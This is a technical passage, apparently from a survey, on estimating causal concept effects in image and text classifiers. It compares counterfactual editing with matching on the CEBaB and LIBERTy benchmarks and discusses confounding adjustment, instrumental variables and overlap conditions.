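The same choice arises with images. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine a causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concept values and leftover variation into an input, and the classifier. They try this on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 labelled celebrity photographs. In their causal model for an age classifier, growing old makes grey hair and glasses more likely. In their model for an attractiveness classifier, makeup influences whether a person appears to have a pointy nose and arched eyebrows.

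Their measure is the probability that an intervention would flip the classifier's decision, among images that it currently places in the other class.

| Intervention | Images | Consequences follow | Only the named concept changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the person old | One woman classified as young | 0.121 | 0 |
| Make the person old | All young people classified as young | 0.972 | 0.966 |
| Add makeup | Young women without makeup, classified as unattractive | 0.410 | 0.353 |

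The first row shows how the gap arises. When the generator ages this woman without changing her hair or adding glasses, the classifier still labels her young. The label changes if she also gets grey hair or glasses, which happens with probability 0.121 in the causal model.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it does not depend on how detailed the list of concepts is. If age is the only concept listed, its entire effect on a photograph counts as direct. If the list also includes hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect. If it includes every visible sign of age, no direct effect remains, even though the classifier and the photographs have not changed.

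This is a good reason to say what stayed fixed when reporting "the direct effect of age". It is a weaker reason to prefer the total effect, because that estimate depends on the arrows in the causal model being right. Bjøru and colleagues found most of their arrows by looking for correlations in the data and asking a language model which way each arrow should point. They acknowledge that one of the arrows, from gender to smiling, may not describe a true causal process. A reader can check a list of fixed concepts against the edited inputs, but can't detect an error in the causal model that way.

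Knowing the correct causal arrows is not enough to rerun the process for a particular person. If age and sex determine whether someone has grey hair, each person follows one of sixteen possible rules, such as "never", "when old" or "when old and male". The result for a person depends on their rule, but the data show only how common grey hair is in each group, not how many people follow each rule. Without further assumptions, the makeup figure could be between 0.401 and 0.442. That range is narrow, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that it can stretch from 0 to 1 for unlikely observations. Editing one concept while holding the others fixed requires none of this information.

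### When one concept cannot change alone

Editing cannot change mutually exclusive concepts one at a time, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. If "daytime" and "night-time" are separate concepts, a photograph cannot gain the second without losing the first. The remedy is to replace them with a single concept, time of day, and specify the two values to compare.

Editing an input can produce a combination of attributes that makes no sense. If an auditor changes an applicant's age from 50 to 28 but keeps their twenty years of experience, the CV contradicts itself. The auditor can instead change both and report their joint effect, or rerun a process whose equations make experience depend on age. Rerunning helps only to the extent that the equations are sensible. Toker and colleagues' equations, for example, occasionally produce an applicant under 33 with a doctorate and at least eleven years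 of work experience.

### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

For several years, CEBaB was the main test of methods for estimating concept effects in text. Abraham and colleagues built it by asking crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews as they would have read if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become a review with a friendly waiter, or one that doesn't mention the waiter. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended one. The difference between a classifier's scores for two versions of a review serves as the reference effect. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change in noise raised it by 0.75.

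In CEBaB's causal graph, none of the four concepts influences another. Changing the service and rerunning the process that produced the review would therefore leave the food, ambiance and noise unchanged, just as editing the review does, so the benchmark cannot show whether a method confuses the two interventions. With real diners, one concept may influence another. For example, someone insulted by the waiter may well judge the food more harshly.

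Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare two ways of finding the missing version of a review. One is to have a language model edit the review, using a prompt that lists the concept to change and the concepts to keep fixed. The fixed concepts always include confounders, which influence both the target concept and the outcome. They also include mediators if the goal is to estimate a direct effect, but not if it is to estimate a total effect. The other way is matching, which means searching a pool of existing reviews for one that has the desired concept value and otherwise resembles the original. Matching is up to a thousand times faster, but the pool may not contain a close match.

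The evaluation covered 24 concept changes on five classifiers. The error score is the average of three distances between the estimated and the reference effect, so 0 is perfect. Language-model edits had errors between 0.28 and 0.32. The best matching method had an error of 0.52. It used an encoder (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers) trained specially for matching. Picking a review at random from those with the desired concept value gave an error of 0.66.

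The most accurate editor was T5, a small model that Gat and colleagues had trained on pairs of original and human-edited reviews. It beat ChatGPT, which had seen at most three examples. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce what a crowdworker would write. But CEBaB can't be used to test whether a crowdworker's edit gives the right effect, because the crowdworkers' edits are its standard of correctness.

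### LIBERTy: rerunning a known process

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy in January 2026 to replace that standard with a process they control. It works as follows:

1. A program draws concept values from the equations, causes before effects.
2. It adds a persona and a template. For a CV, the persona contains a reason for choosing the career, a professional skill and a family anecdote, and the template is an outline based on a real personal statement.
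3. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, persona and template.
4. The program changes one concept and recalculates everything that depends on it, using the same chance terms. GPT-4o then writes a second text from the same persona and template.

GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word. If it sampled words at random, the second text might tell a different story, and it would be impossible to tell how much of a change in score came from the concept. But deterministic decoding alone would yield only one, rather generic text for each set of concept values. The personas and templates add some variety, and because they are recorded, the program can hold them fixed.

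There are three datasets. In the first, a classifier predicts from an interview with a nurse whether the nurse has experienced violence at work. In the second, it classifies a patient's forum post as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In the third, it rates a job applicant from a personal statement. Together the test sets contain 3,247 pairs of texts, most a little over 300 words long.

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five classifiers. They trained three small models on the task (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and gave the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. One method used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the texts, and five were kinds of matching. Another erased the concept from the classifier's internal representation, and the last scored concepts for a whole dataset but not for single texts.

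Besides the error score, they measured order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly predicts, for each class, which of two possible concept changes to the same text would raise that class's probability more. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model edits | 0.28–0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
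| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The CEBaB column comes from Gat and colleagues, who used different classifiers from Toker and colleagues and a single match instead of an average over three, so only the order of the methods within each column is comparable. Edits go from the most accurate of the four methods on CEBaB to the least accurate. Matching with the label-trained encoder goes from last on CEBaB, where it did no better than a random choice, to first.

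### Why the order changed

Toker and colleagues' explanation is that people and language models edit similarly, by making small changes to the existing text. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark of human edits by imitating people. T5's success on CEBaB after training on human edits supports this part of their explanation. In LIBERTy, the reference text comes from rerunning the process that produced the original, and an editor does not know that process. Matched texts also come from that process, so they reflect how its concepts occur together.

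The disease data fit less well with the idea that edits failed mainly because they did not carry a change through to its consequences. Five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept, so for those symptoms an edit and a rerun should change the same thing. But edits did worst on these data, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. For Llama-3.1, order-faithfulness was 0.10, far below random guessing. Many of the edits may not have changed the classifier's output at all, which could explain the low score, since a predicted difference of zero does not have the right sign.

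Comparing prompts on the CV data, using the three trained classifiers, gives a rough idea of how much the consequences matter. Telling Gemini to change one concept and keep everything else the same gave an error of 0.59. The best prompt, which listed all the concepts with a note that some might need adjusting, reduced the error to 0.54. (Toker and colleagues call this prompt "Fix All" and name a different one as the best, but its wording and their own results contradict them.) The label-trained matching method had an average error of 0.28 on the same data and classifiers, so allowing Gemini to adjust other concepts closed only about a sixth of the gap. Gemini did not know the equations and may have adjusted the wrong things, so this doesn't rule out the explanation, but other explanations could account for much of the gap.

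GPT-4o wrote both texts in each reference pair and every text in the matching pool, whereas Gemini wrote the edits, so a classifier may react to the difference in style. The two texts in a reference pair also differ in more than the concept. In one published example, the program removes a patient's slight weakness, and GPT-4o's new post also gains a sentence about how fulfilling the patient finds her job. Deterministic decoding ensures that the same prompt gives the same text, but a small change to the prompt can still alter sentences unrelated to the concept. The reference effect includes the classifier's reaction to those changes, but an effect estimated from an edit that leaves those sentences alone does not.

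Some of the label-trained encoder's advantage may come from its resemblance to the classifier. The encoder is a DeBERTa model, and its error was 0.16 when the classifier was another DeBERTa model trained on the same task, but 0.48 when the classifier was GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CVs, edits had a lower error than matching (0.43 against 0.50), although matching was slightly better on order-faithfulness.

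A cleaner experiment would give the editor the recalculated concept values and also use GPT-4o for the editing. If the edits still did badly, neither the omission of downstream changes nor the use of a different model could fully explain the result. LIBERTy shows that a method's rank depends heavily on how the reference texts were produced, but it is too early to conclude that matching is better than editing in general.

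The benchmark is also limited as evidence about real inputs. The texts are synthetic, and human annotators could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the CVs. The causal graphs draw on earlier studies and statistics, but Toker and colleagues chose the equations themselves, including one that adds a race code to an age code to produce a level of education. They reply that a benchmark needs a known process, not a realistic one, because it is meant to compare methods for explaining a classifier. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but an auditor who wants to know how real applicants would fare needs equations that describe real applicants. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and a current model might edit much more accurately. Better editing would still not make the two interventions the same, because even a perfect edit of the name and pronouns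 would leave the bachelor's degree in place.

### What a description of the intervention has to include

A description of an edit should give the old and new values, the words that count as expressing them, and the concepts that stay fixed. For example, an auditor could write, "We replaced women's first names and pronouns with men's and left every other word unchanged." Writing only that they "changed the applicant's sex" would not give someone else enough detail to reproduce the result.

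A rerun needs a longer description than an edit, because more things change. The description should include the causal graph and equations, so readers can see which concepts follow the change and by how much. It should also say what stays the same, such as race, age, the persona, the template and the chance terms, and which model writes the text with which settings. If the equations are partly guesswork, the auditor can run several plausible versions and report the range of effects.

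In both cases the description should specify whose CVs the effect is averaged over. Changing women to men and changing men to women can give effects of different sizes, for example if the classifier uses sex only when experience is short and the women in the sample have less experience.

An auditor who has a causal model can report both effects. For the invented classifier above, the effect is 0.02 for the edit and 0.06 for the rerun. The difference of 0.04 is the part that comes through education, and it would disappear if the process gave men and women the same education, even with the classifier unchanged.

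## Deciding what must be held fixed

LIBERTy can rerun the process that produces a CV because it defines that process. Most auditors have only a collection of existing CVs, reviews or photographs, so they have to compare inputs that have the concept with inputs that don't. Ignorability requires them to hold enough other properties fixed that nothing else that matters to the classifier differs, and the hard part is choosing which properties.

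### Hidden causes leave a trace in the input

In medicine, factors missing from the records can confound a comparison. Poverty, for example, can make a patient less likely to get a drug and more likely to die. But a classifier's output depends only on its input, so two identical photographs get the same score regardless of who took them or where. Something outside the photograph can therefore distort the comparison only by changing features of the photograph other than the concept.

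Suppose that wealthy diners complain about service more often than other diners. If their wealth has no other influence on their reviews, the analyst can ignore it. But if wealthy diners also use longer words, and the classifier responds to long words, then comparing reviews with and without complaints mixes the effects of complaint and vocabulary. Holding vocabulary fixed solves this problem, even if the analyst never learns anyone's income. The problem is harder when the confounder affects the wording of the complaint itself, as with the milder complaints about expensive restaurants. The analyst then has to hold the restaurant's price fixed, because a review without a complaint has no complaint wording to hold fixed.

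A property can confound the comparison only if it occurs more or less often with the concept than without it and the classifier responds to it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, about 99.35% of people with blonde hair wear no necktie, according to *E-TCAV* (2026). If other people wear ties more often, a classifier that responds to ties will give blonde people a different average score even if it ignores hair. CelebA has labels for neckties, so an analyst can hold them fixed, but it has only 40 labels, and a face photograph has many more properties than that.

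### The car and the road, with and without a label

In the street photographs, the score was 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.5Z, where C stands for a car and Z for a road. If someone has labelled the roads, the analyst can compare pictures with and without a car separately for each value of Z. Among pictures with a road, the scores are 0.8 and 0.7. Among pictures without one, they are 0.3 and 0.2. Half of all pictures contain a road, so the adjusted average is

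0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1

which is the CaCE. If nobody has labelled the roads, the analyst has only the overall averages of 0.7 and 0.3, and the estimate stays at 0.4.

But the roads are still in the photographs, so the analyst can go back and label them. A doctor who later suspects that poverty mattered usually can't recover patients' incomes from old charts. In this example, pictures with a car score either 0.8 or 0.3, and anyone who compares the two groups will notice the roads. Real classifiers rarely produce such a clean split, and they can respond to things that people overlook, such as the faint patterns left by a camera's image compression.

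The labels also have to be accurate. Suppose the annotator gets the road wrong in 10% of the pictures, at random. Among pictures labelled "road", a road is really there in 97% of those with a car (0.36 / 0.37) but only 69% of those without one (0.09 / 0.13). That is a gap of 0.28, and pictures labelled "no road" have a gap of the same size. The adjusted average is therefore

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.24

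A label that is right nine times out of ten removes only about half of the bias. This is because cars and roads are so strongly correlated that a "road" label on a picture without a car has a fair chance of being wrong.

### Common causes, consequences and common effects

Cars and roads occur together in the example because they have a common cause, the photographer's position. Holding either the position or the road fixed removes the bias, because apart from its effect through the car, the position affects the score only through the road. The analyst can choose whichever is easier to record.

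Pearl's back-door criterion turns this into a general rule for total effects. A back-door path is a chain of arrows that connects the concept to the output and begins with an arrow pointing into the concept, such as car ← position → road → picture → output. The adjustment variables must block every such path and must not include anything the concept influences (*Causal Spatio-Temporal Prediction*, 2025).

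Whether the road is a suitable adjustment variable therefore depends on why it accompanies the car. Suppose the pictures came from an illustrator who usually adds a road after drawing a car. The four kinds of picture could occur in the same proportions as before, with the same scores, but the road would now be a consequence of the car. Setting "car" to 1 would make a road more likely, so the total effect would be 0.4, and the adjusted average of 0.1 would be the direct effect. Because the table of pictures is identical in both cases, the analyst cannot determine which one applies from the labels for both concepts and has to know something about how the pictures were made.

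Likewise, sex affects education in LIBERTy's CVs, so an auditor should hold education fixed to estimate the direct effect of sex, but not to estimate its total effect.

Holding a consequence of the concept fixed can create a new bias. Suppose that being male and coming from a wealthy family both make a master's degree more likely, and that wealth shows on a CV as an expensive hobby such as sailing. Women who earn the degree without the advantage men have will come from wealthy families more often than men with the same degree, so the two groups will also differ in their hobbies. If the classifier scores sailing favorably, the auditor has to hold the hobby fixed too, although sex has no influence on it.

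The same thing happens with common effects. Suppose half of all restaurant reviews describe good service and half describe good food, independently of each other. A classifier's score is

0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4F

where S is 1 for good service and F is 1 for good food. The effect of good service is 0.3, and the plain difference is also 0.3 because service and food are unrelated. Now suppose diners give three stars when exactly one of the two was good, and an analyst compares only three-star reviews in the hope of making the comparison fairer. The reviews with good service all describe bad food and score 0.5. The reviews with bad service all describe good food and score 0.6. Good service now seems to lower the score by 0.1.

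The classifier never receives the star rating, so the rating cannot affect the score. Selecting on the rating still biases the estimate, because it links service to food, and the classifier responds to food. An analyst can have this bias without adjusting for anything, for example by using data from a website that publishes only "balanced" three-star reviews.

### Why holding the whole input fixed does not work

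Holding the entire input fixed would also fix the trace that every confounder leaves in it. Ignorability would then hold automatically, because each input has only one score. But since no photograph both contains a car and lacks one, overlap would fail completely and leave nothing to compare.

A less extreme option is to hold fixed a summary of the input, such as the list of numbers that an existing image network computes from it. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, work out when such summaries suffice for estimating a treatment effect if images or texts are a source of confounding. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning, because another network could mix them differently without losing any information. Statistical methods that assume that only a few of the numbers matter, or that their influences add up, are therefore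 hard to justify. Schulte and colleagues argue that neural networks largely avoid this problem.

Holding a summary of the image fixed works best when the treatment is outside the image, as when a doctor chooses a drug after looking at a scan. If the treatment is a car in the photograph, any good summary will record the car along with the road, and holding it fixed leaves few or no comparisons between images with and without a car. The analyst needs a summary that records the road but not the car.

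### Learning a substitute for the missing labels

In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) try to construct such a summary. They take a vector that a language model computes from each review, remove everything that the labelled concepts can predict linearly, and call what remains pseudo-concepts. A linear model then predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB, the hand-edited restaurant reviews, by hiding one or two of the four concept labels. For a BERT classifier with two labels hidden, their method's average error in the estimated effects was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a regression on the remaining labels alone. With one label hidden, the errors were 0.99 and 1.10. They attribute the improvement to reduced bias from the missing concepts.

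The car and the road suggest a different explanation. The best linear prediction of Z from C is 0.2 + 0.6C, so we can write Z = 0.2 + 0.6C + R, where R is the part of the road that cars do not predict. R is a perfect pseudo-concept. Substituting it into the formula for the score gives

0.2 + 0.1C + 0.5(0.2 + 0.6C + R) = 0.3 + 0.4C + 0.5R

The new formula predicts every score exactly, but the coefficient of C is still 0.4. In least-squares regression, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts never changes those concepts' coefficients. The bias comes from the part of the road variable that is correlated with cars, which the method has removed from the pseudo-concept.

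The errors could fall anyway because Gao and Chen calculate the effect for a single review by predicting the score of the changed review and subtracting the actual score of the original. Pseudo-concepts contain information about the rest of the review, so they make this prediction more accurate even if the estimated effect of the concept is as biased as before.

A more ambitious approach is to assume that a few hidden factors helped produce the data and to estimate them with a latent-variable model. Many such models are variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a short code and learn to rebuild the input from it. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* presents UnCoVAEr, a model of this kind for images. It learns a code for the unlabelled factors that influence both the labelled concepts and the outcome, and the analyst then adjusts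 for the code as if it were a label.

Many codes can rebuild the images equally well, and some would mix the road with the car. UnCoVAEr uses the labelled concepts and the outcomes to narrow down the possibilities. Under the method's assumptions, the resulting code is provably sufficient for back-door adjustment. In tests on CelebA and on MorphoMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with controlled changes of shape, its estimates of concept effects were less biased than those of rival methods, including other latent-variable models.

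There is reason to be careful with this family of methods. An earlier member, the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), is meant for cases in which nobody has recorded the confounder but the data contain noisy signs of it. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) examined whether CEVAE's estimate approaches the true effect as the data grow. This property is also called consistency, but it is unrelated to the condition of the same name that links recorded and hypothetical outputs.

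Their first test used data with linear relationships and normally distributed variables. Here they proved that a simple version of CEVAE with a one-number code gives the correct effect, given unlimited data and training that finds the best possible fit. In their experiments, a much larger version with neural networks and a ten-number code also converged to the correct effect.

When the linear version had a code of two numbers, training from some starting points gave a wrong effect, even though the model's fit was indistinguishable from that of a model with the right effect. Such failures were rare with random starting points, because these models tend to leave unneeded parts of the code unused. When Rissanen and Marttinen prevented that in a linear model with a ten-number code, the estimates became systematically wrong.

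The next test made every variable, including the confounder, binary. CEVAE still assumed that the confounder was normally distributed. Its estimates were reasonable, but they did not converge to the true effect however much data it had. Estimates from a formula designed for binary data kept improving with more data. A version of CEVAE that represented the confounder as binary could also give correct answers, though on some data sets training got stuck at a poor solution.

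The theorem that CEVAE's estimates are correct assumes that the model has already recovered the full distribution of the data, including the hidden confounder. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that recovering the confounder is the whole difficulty, and that the rest is the standard adjustment formula.

UnCoVAEr's proof is meant to close this gap. If its assumptions hold, two equally good fits should not lead to different effects. The failure with binary data is a separate problem, because a model whose assumptions do not match the data can have a single best answer that is wrong. Such assumptions can be quite specific. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024), for example, obtains a guarantee by assuming that the hidden factors follow a Gaussian mixture and that a piecewise linear function turns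 them into the observed data. An analyst would probably struggle to check this for the unlabelled contents of street photographs.

Training the model several times does not identify the effect either. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) reports an experiment with coloured digits and a hidden confounder. Across five training runs, an ordinary variational autoencoder consistently gave almost the same result for both values of the treatment, which would mean no effect, while a second model consistently found a difference. A third method, designed to look for different explanations of the same data, produced a range of answers. On CelebA photographs with a hidden "attractive" label, the first two models again varied little between runs, while the third found a range within the limits that the data allow. An estimate may be stable only because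 every run of a model relies on the same assumptions. Without further assumptions about the hidden confounder, the data may support only a range of effects.

Even if a model recovers the unlabelled factors perfectly, an analyst cannot tell from it why they accompany the concept. If the model recovered the road from the illustrator's pictures, adjusting for the road's code would give an estimate of 0.1, which would be wrong for an analyst who wanted the total effect, 0.4.

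### Using the true label as an instrument

Economists often deal with unrecorded confounders by finding an instrumental variable, which influences the treatment but is unrelated to the confounders. Suppose a lottery offers some people a place in a job-training scheme. People who attend may be more motivated than people who don't, but the lottery is unrelated to motivation. The analyst first predicts attendance from the lottery and then relates earnings to the predicted attendance. This removes the influence of motivation, as long as the lottery affects earnings only through the training.

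Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, apply the idea to concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts from an image and then predict a label from the concepts. Their data are 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with annotations for 312 concepts such as "has a green back". The species serves as the instrument. In their causal model, an annotation has three parts:

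annotation = part due to the species + part due to the context + chance

The context might be greenish light or leaves behind the bird. If context is unrelated to species, it averages out to the same constant for every species:

E( annotation | species ) = part due to the species + constant

Bahadori and Heckerman therefore replace each bird's annotations with the averages for its species and train the network to predict those. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, reflections had apparently led the annotator to mark the back as definitely green, a value of 1. The average for the species was 0.12, and the retrained network predicted 0.11.

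For 112 of the 312 concepts, the image predicted the annotations better than the species did. Bahadori and Heckerman take this as evidence of noise or confounding, but real variation within a species would produce the same pattern. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so averaging over the species would give a brown female some of the males' redness.

The method raised the correlation between the concept values predicted from images and those predicted from species from 0.406 to 0.508. This is weak evidence that it removed confounding, because the method trains the image network to predict species averages. It also raised how often the correct species for a photograph was among the model's top five guesses, from 39.5% to 49.3%. This gain is useful, but it could also come from training on concept values that depend only on the species.

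Tests on synthetic data are more informative because the true concepts are known. The ordinary method's error persisted as the sample grew. Using the instrument brought the estimates closer to the truth, but it recovered the true concepts fully only when the confounder and the label influenced separate parts of the data.

The crucial assumption is that the context is unrelated to the label. This is least plausible for the contexts that should most concern an auditor, since classifiers learn to rely on backgrounds largely because backgrounds help predict the label. Gulls often appear over water in photographs, so a bird classifier may learn to use water as a sign of gulls. If the water tints their feathers blue, the average annotation for gulls will include the tint. Averaging therefore removes contexts that vary at random between species but keeps those a classifier is most likely to rely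 on.

The species is also too coarse an instrument to separate every concept. Averaging leaves 200 sets of concept values, one per species, which is too few to determine separate linear effects for 312 concepts. If two concepts have the same average in every species, we can't tell from the averages which one matters. Bahadori and Heckerman's method is better suited to their main aim, cleaning up the concept values and ranking them as explanations, than to estimating a CaCE.

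### Sending every output through named concepts

The remaining option is to build a model in which no unlabelled property has a separate route to the output. Rountree and colleagues do this with CCW-Net, which passes every input through one internal vector per concept. A vector's length indicates whether its concept is present, and its direction can encode the form the concept takes.

Ignorability follows from the design. Let M be the full set of concept vectors, X the input, and U any chance element in the last part of the network. The output is then h(M, U). If the analyst sets the vectors to m, the output becomes h(m, U), which varies only with U. The vectors that the network would otherwise have computed depend on the input and on earlier chance elements, all of which are independent of U. Therefore

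h(m, U) ⊥ M | X

The analyst does not need a list of common causes or a causal graph of the concepts. There is no such proof for ordinary photographs, because the photographer's position can influence both the car and the rest of the picture.

To encourage the vectors to behave as their names suggest, extra terms in the training objective penalise the network if concepts labelled absent affect the output, if the concepts labelled present are not enough to produce it, or if the concepts' contributions do not add up. Rountree and colleagues measure how much of the effect on the output goes through concepts labelled present. In a simulation in which one aircraft follows another, the share was 94.5%, compared with 88.1% without the extra terms and 50.0% for an earlier design. On bird photographs, it was 91.3% without the extra terms, compared with 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model.

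These are effects of the vectors, and a vector can encode more than the concept it is named after. Rountree and colleagues tested this by adding a placebo concept to the aircraft model. The placebo accounted for 98.2% of the effect without the extra training terms and still accounted for 28.2% with them. In a larger version of the model, wrong labels in 10% of the training data lowered the right concepts' share of the effect from 97.3% to 71.6%, although the model recognised the concepts almost as accurately as before.

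In another test, they merged "climb" and "dive" into one concept. The aircraft is always doing one or the other, so the merged label is always "present" and gives no information about which. The model's control commands were still as accurate as before (mean squared error 0.122, against 0.123), so information about climbing and diving must have reached the output through vectors whose labels did not distinguish the two. Concepts labelled present carried 97.4% of the effect, so a high share does not show that each vector contains only the concept it is named after. Bjøru and colleagues describe the same risk for image generators. If two concepts often occur together and only one is listed, the generator may learn a mixture of both under the listed concept's name.

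Suppose a model of the street photographs has a single internal vector, labelled "car", that also encodes whether there is a road. If we take a random picture without a car and replace its vector with the one from a random picture with a car, the output rises by 0.4 on average. This is the unconfounded effect of changing the vector, but it is four times the effect of adding a car to the picture. The missing road label causes the same error as before, but now by affecting what "car" means inside the model.

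To use CCW-Net on an existing classifier, the auditor also has to freeze the early layers and replace the later ones with new layers that compute the concept vectors and the output. If the company keeps using the original classifier, the auditor has measured the effects of concepts in a different model.

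## Overlap when the input itself determines the concept

When an auditor wants to study the original classifier, holding the entire text fixed still ensures ignorability but violates overlap. Given the full text of a review, the probability that it contains a complaint about the service is 0 or 1.

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) call this violation only apparent, because reviews with and without a complaint can still be alike in everything else that matters, such as food, price and style. A description of those properties would be enough to compare the reviews.

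### How much a description gives away

The propensity score is the probability that a text has the concept, given the description that the analyst holds fixed. Effect estimates become erratic well before it reaches 0 or 1. If 99% of the reviews with a certain description contain a complaint, the classifier's average score for all of them without a complaint has to be estimated from the remaining 1%, and a few unusual scores can change the estimate substantially. Many methods therefore require strict overlap, which means that the propensity score lies between some margin η and 1 − η for every text.

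*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding strict overlap is when the description is long. Under strict overlap, no model can predict the concept from the description with accuracy above 1 − η. If a simple model predicts complaints from the description with 97% accuracy, the margin η can be at most 0.03.

They also bound how far the two groups can differ on average. Suppose half of the texts have the concept, the margin is 0.1, and the description consists of p uncorrelated numbers. The average difference between the groups' means is then at most 2.67/√p standard deviations. This is 0.27 for 100 numbers and 0.10 for 768, a common length for an embedding (the list of numbers a language model computes from a text). The bound is looser if the numbers are strongly correlated, as they may well be in an embedding.

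Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, turn predictive accuracy into a limit on how many texts are usable. Let R be the error rate of the best possible prediction of the concept from the description. Every text with a propensity score between α and 1 − α contributes at least α to that error, so

share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α

At most 30% of the texts can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 if the error rate is 3%, and at most 10% can if it is 1%. An analyst can check this before estimating any effect by measuring any trained model's error on new texts, which is an upper estimate of R.

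To get overlap in ordinary data, D'Amour and colleagues suggest finding a short summary of the variables that keeps everything that predicts the treatment. This does not help with a full text, because a summary that keeps everything that predicts a complaint has to keep the complaint. Gui and Veitch instead build their summary from what predicts the outcome.

### Gui and Veitch's two-number summary

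In their causal model, a writer starts with a value of the concept, C, and with other things to express, Z, such as the product under review. The resulting text X has three relevant parts:

- X_C depends only on the concept, like the sentence "The service was terrible."
- X_Z depends only on the other things, like the description of a dish.
- X_CZ depends on both. The length of a review is an example, if bad service makes people write more and makes customers of expensive restaurants write more still.

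A reader perceives the concept from the text and then reacts, for example by answering an email sooner. Gui and Veitch define the effect of the concept on that reaction as a controlled direct effect (CDE):

CDE = average of { E( Y | X_CZ, X_Z, do(C = 1) ) − E( Y | X_CZ, X_Z, do(C = 0) ) }

The average runs over the values of X_CZ and X_Z in texts that have the concept. In the review example, the CDE compares what happened in reviews with a complaint to what would have happened without the complaint, had the dish description and the length stayed the same. It excludes any effect that bad service has by making reviews longer.

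Their first theorem says that existing texts identify the CDE under three conditions:

1. The text affects the outcome only through the perceived concept, X_CZ and X_Z.
2. Given X_CZ and X_Z, the probability of the concept is above 0 and below 1.
3. Readers always perceive the concept value that the writer intended.

The analyst does not have to find the three parts of the text. Let Q(c, X) be the expected outcome for text X when the concept has value c. It is enough to adjust for the pair

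( Q(0, X), Q(1, X) )

The argument goes as follows.

1. X_CZ and X_Z block every back-door path between the concept and the outcome. Among texts that agree on them, the analyst can compare those with and without the concept, and the second condition guarantees that both kinds exist.
2. By the first condition, X_C adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome once the concept value is known. Q(c, X) therefore depends on the text only through X_CZ and X_Z.
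3. The probability of the concept given the pair is an average of probabilities that are all strictly between 0 and 1, so it also lies strictly between them. Overlap holds.
4. Texts with the same pair have the same expected outcome under each value of the concept, so adjusting for the pair removes the confounding.

In the street photographs, the pair is (0.7, 0.8) for every picture with a road and (0.2, 0.3) for every picture without one, so it shows whether a picture has a road but not whether it has a car. Comparing pictures with the same pair gives the correct effect, 0.1.

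### Estimating the effect

Gui and Veitch train a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict the outcome separately for each value of the concept. It also has to predict the concept, which discourages it from discarding information about confounders. A second model then estimates the propensity score g from the two predicted outcomes alone. With n₁ texts that have the concept, the estimate is

(1/n₁) · { Σ ( Y − Q(0, X) ) − Σ ( Y − Q(0, X) ) · g/(1 − g) }

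where the first sum runs over texts with the concept and the second over texts without it. The second sum is a correction. If the outcome model predicts too low for texts without the concept, it probably also does so for similar texts with the concept, and the weights g/(1 − g) give the most influence to the most similar texts.

For confidence intervals to be trustworthy, the outcome model's error has to shrink faster than 1/√n without the correction, but only faster than 1/n^¼ with it, where n is the number of texts. For 10,000 texts, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^¼ is 0.1.

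They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The concept was a five-star rating, as opposed to one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome from these two labels and random noise, so the true effect was known. The table shows one setting with strong confounding, little noise and a true effect of 1. Coverage is the share of the 100 simulations in which a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

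| Method | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.143 | – |
| Outcome model without the correction | 0.376 | 0% |
| With correction, Gaussian process for g | 0.059 | 84% |
| With correction, logistic regression for g | 0.057 | 84% |
| With correction, nearest neighbours for g | 0.334 | 0% |

The correction clearly helps, but coverage is still below 95%, ranging from 57% to 87% across all eight settings. Gui and Veitch attribute the shortfall to inaccurate outcome models, and coverage did come close to 95% in the simulations where those models were most accurate. The last row is more worrying because their second theorem guarantees valid intervals in large samples even if g comes from a nearest-neighbour method, yet with more than 10,000 reviews this version was hardly better than no correction.

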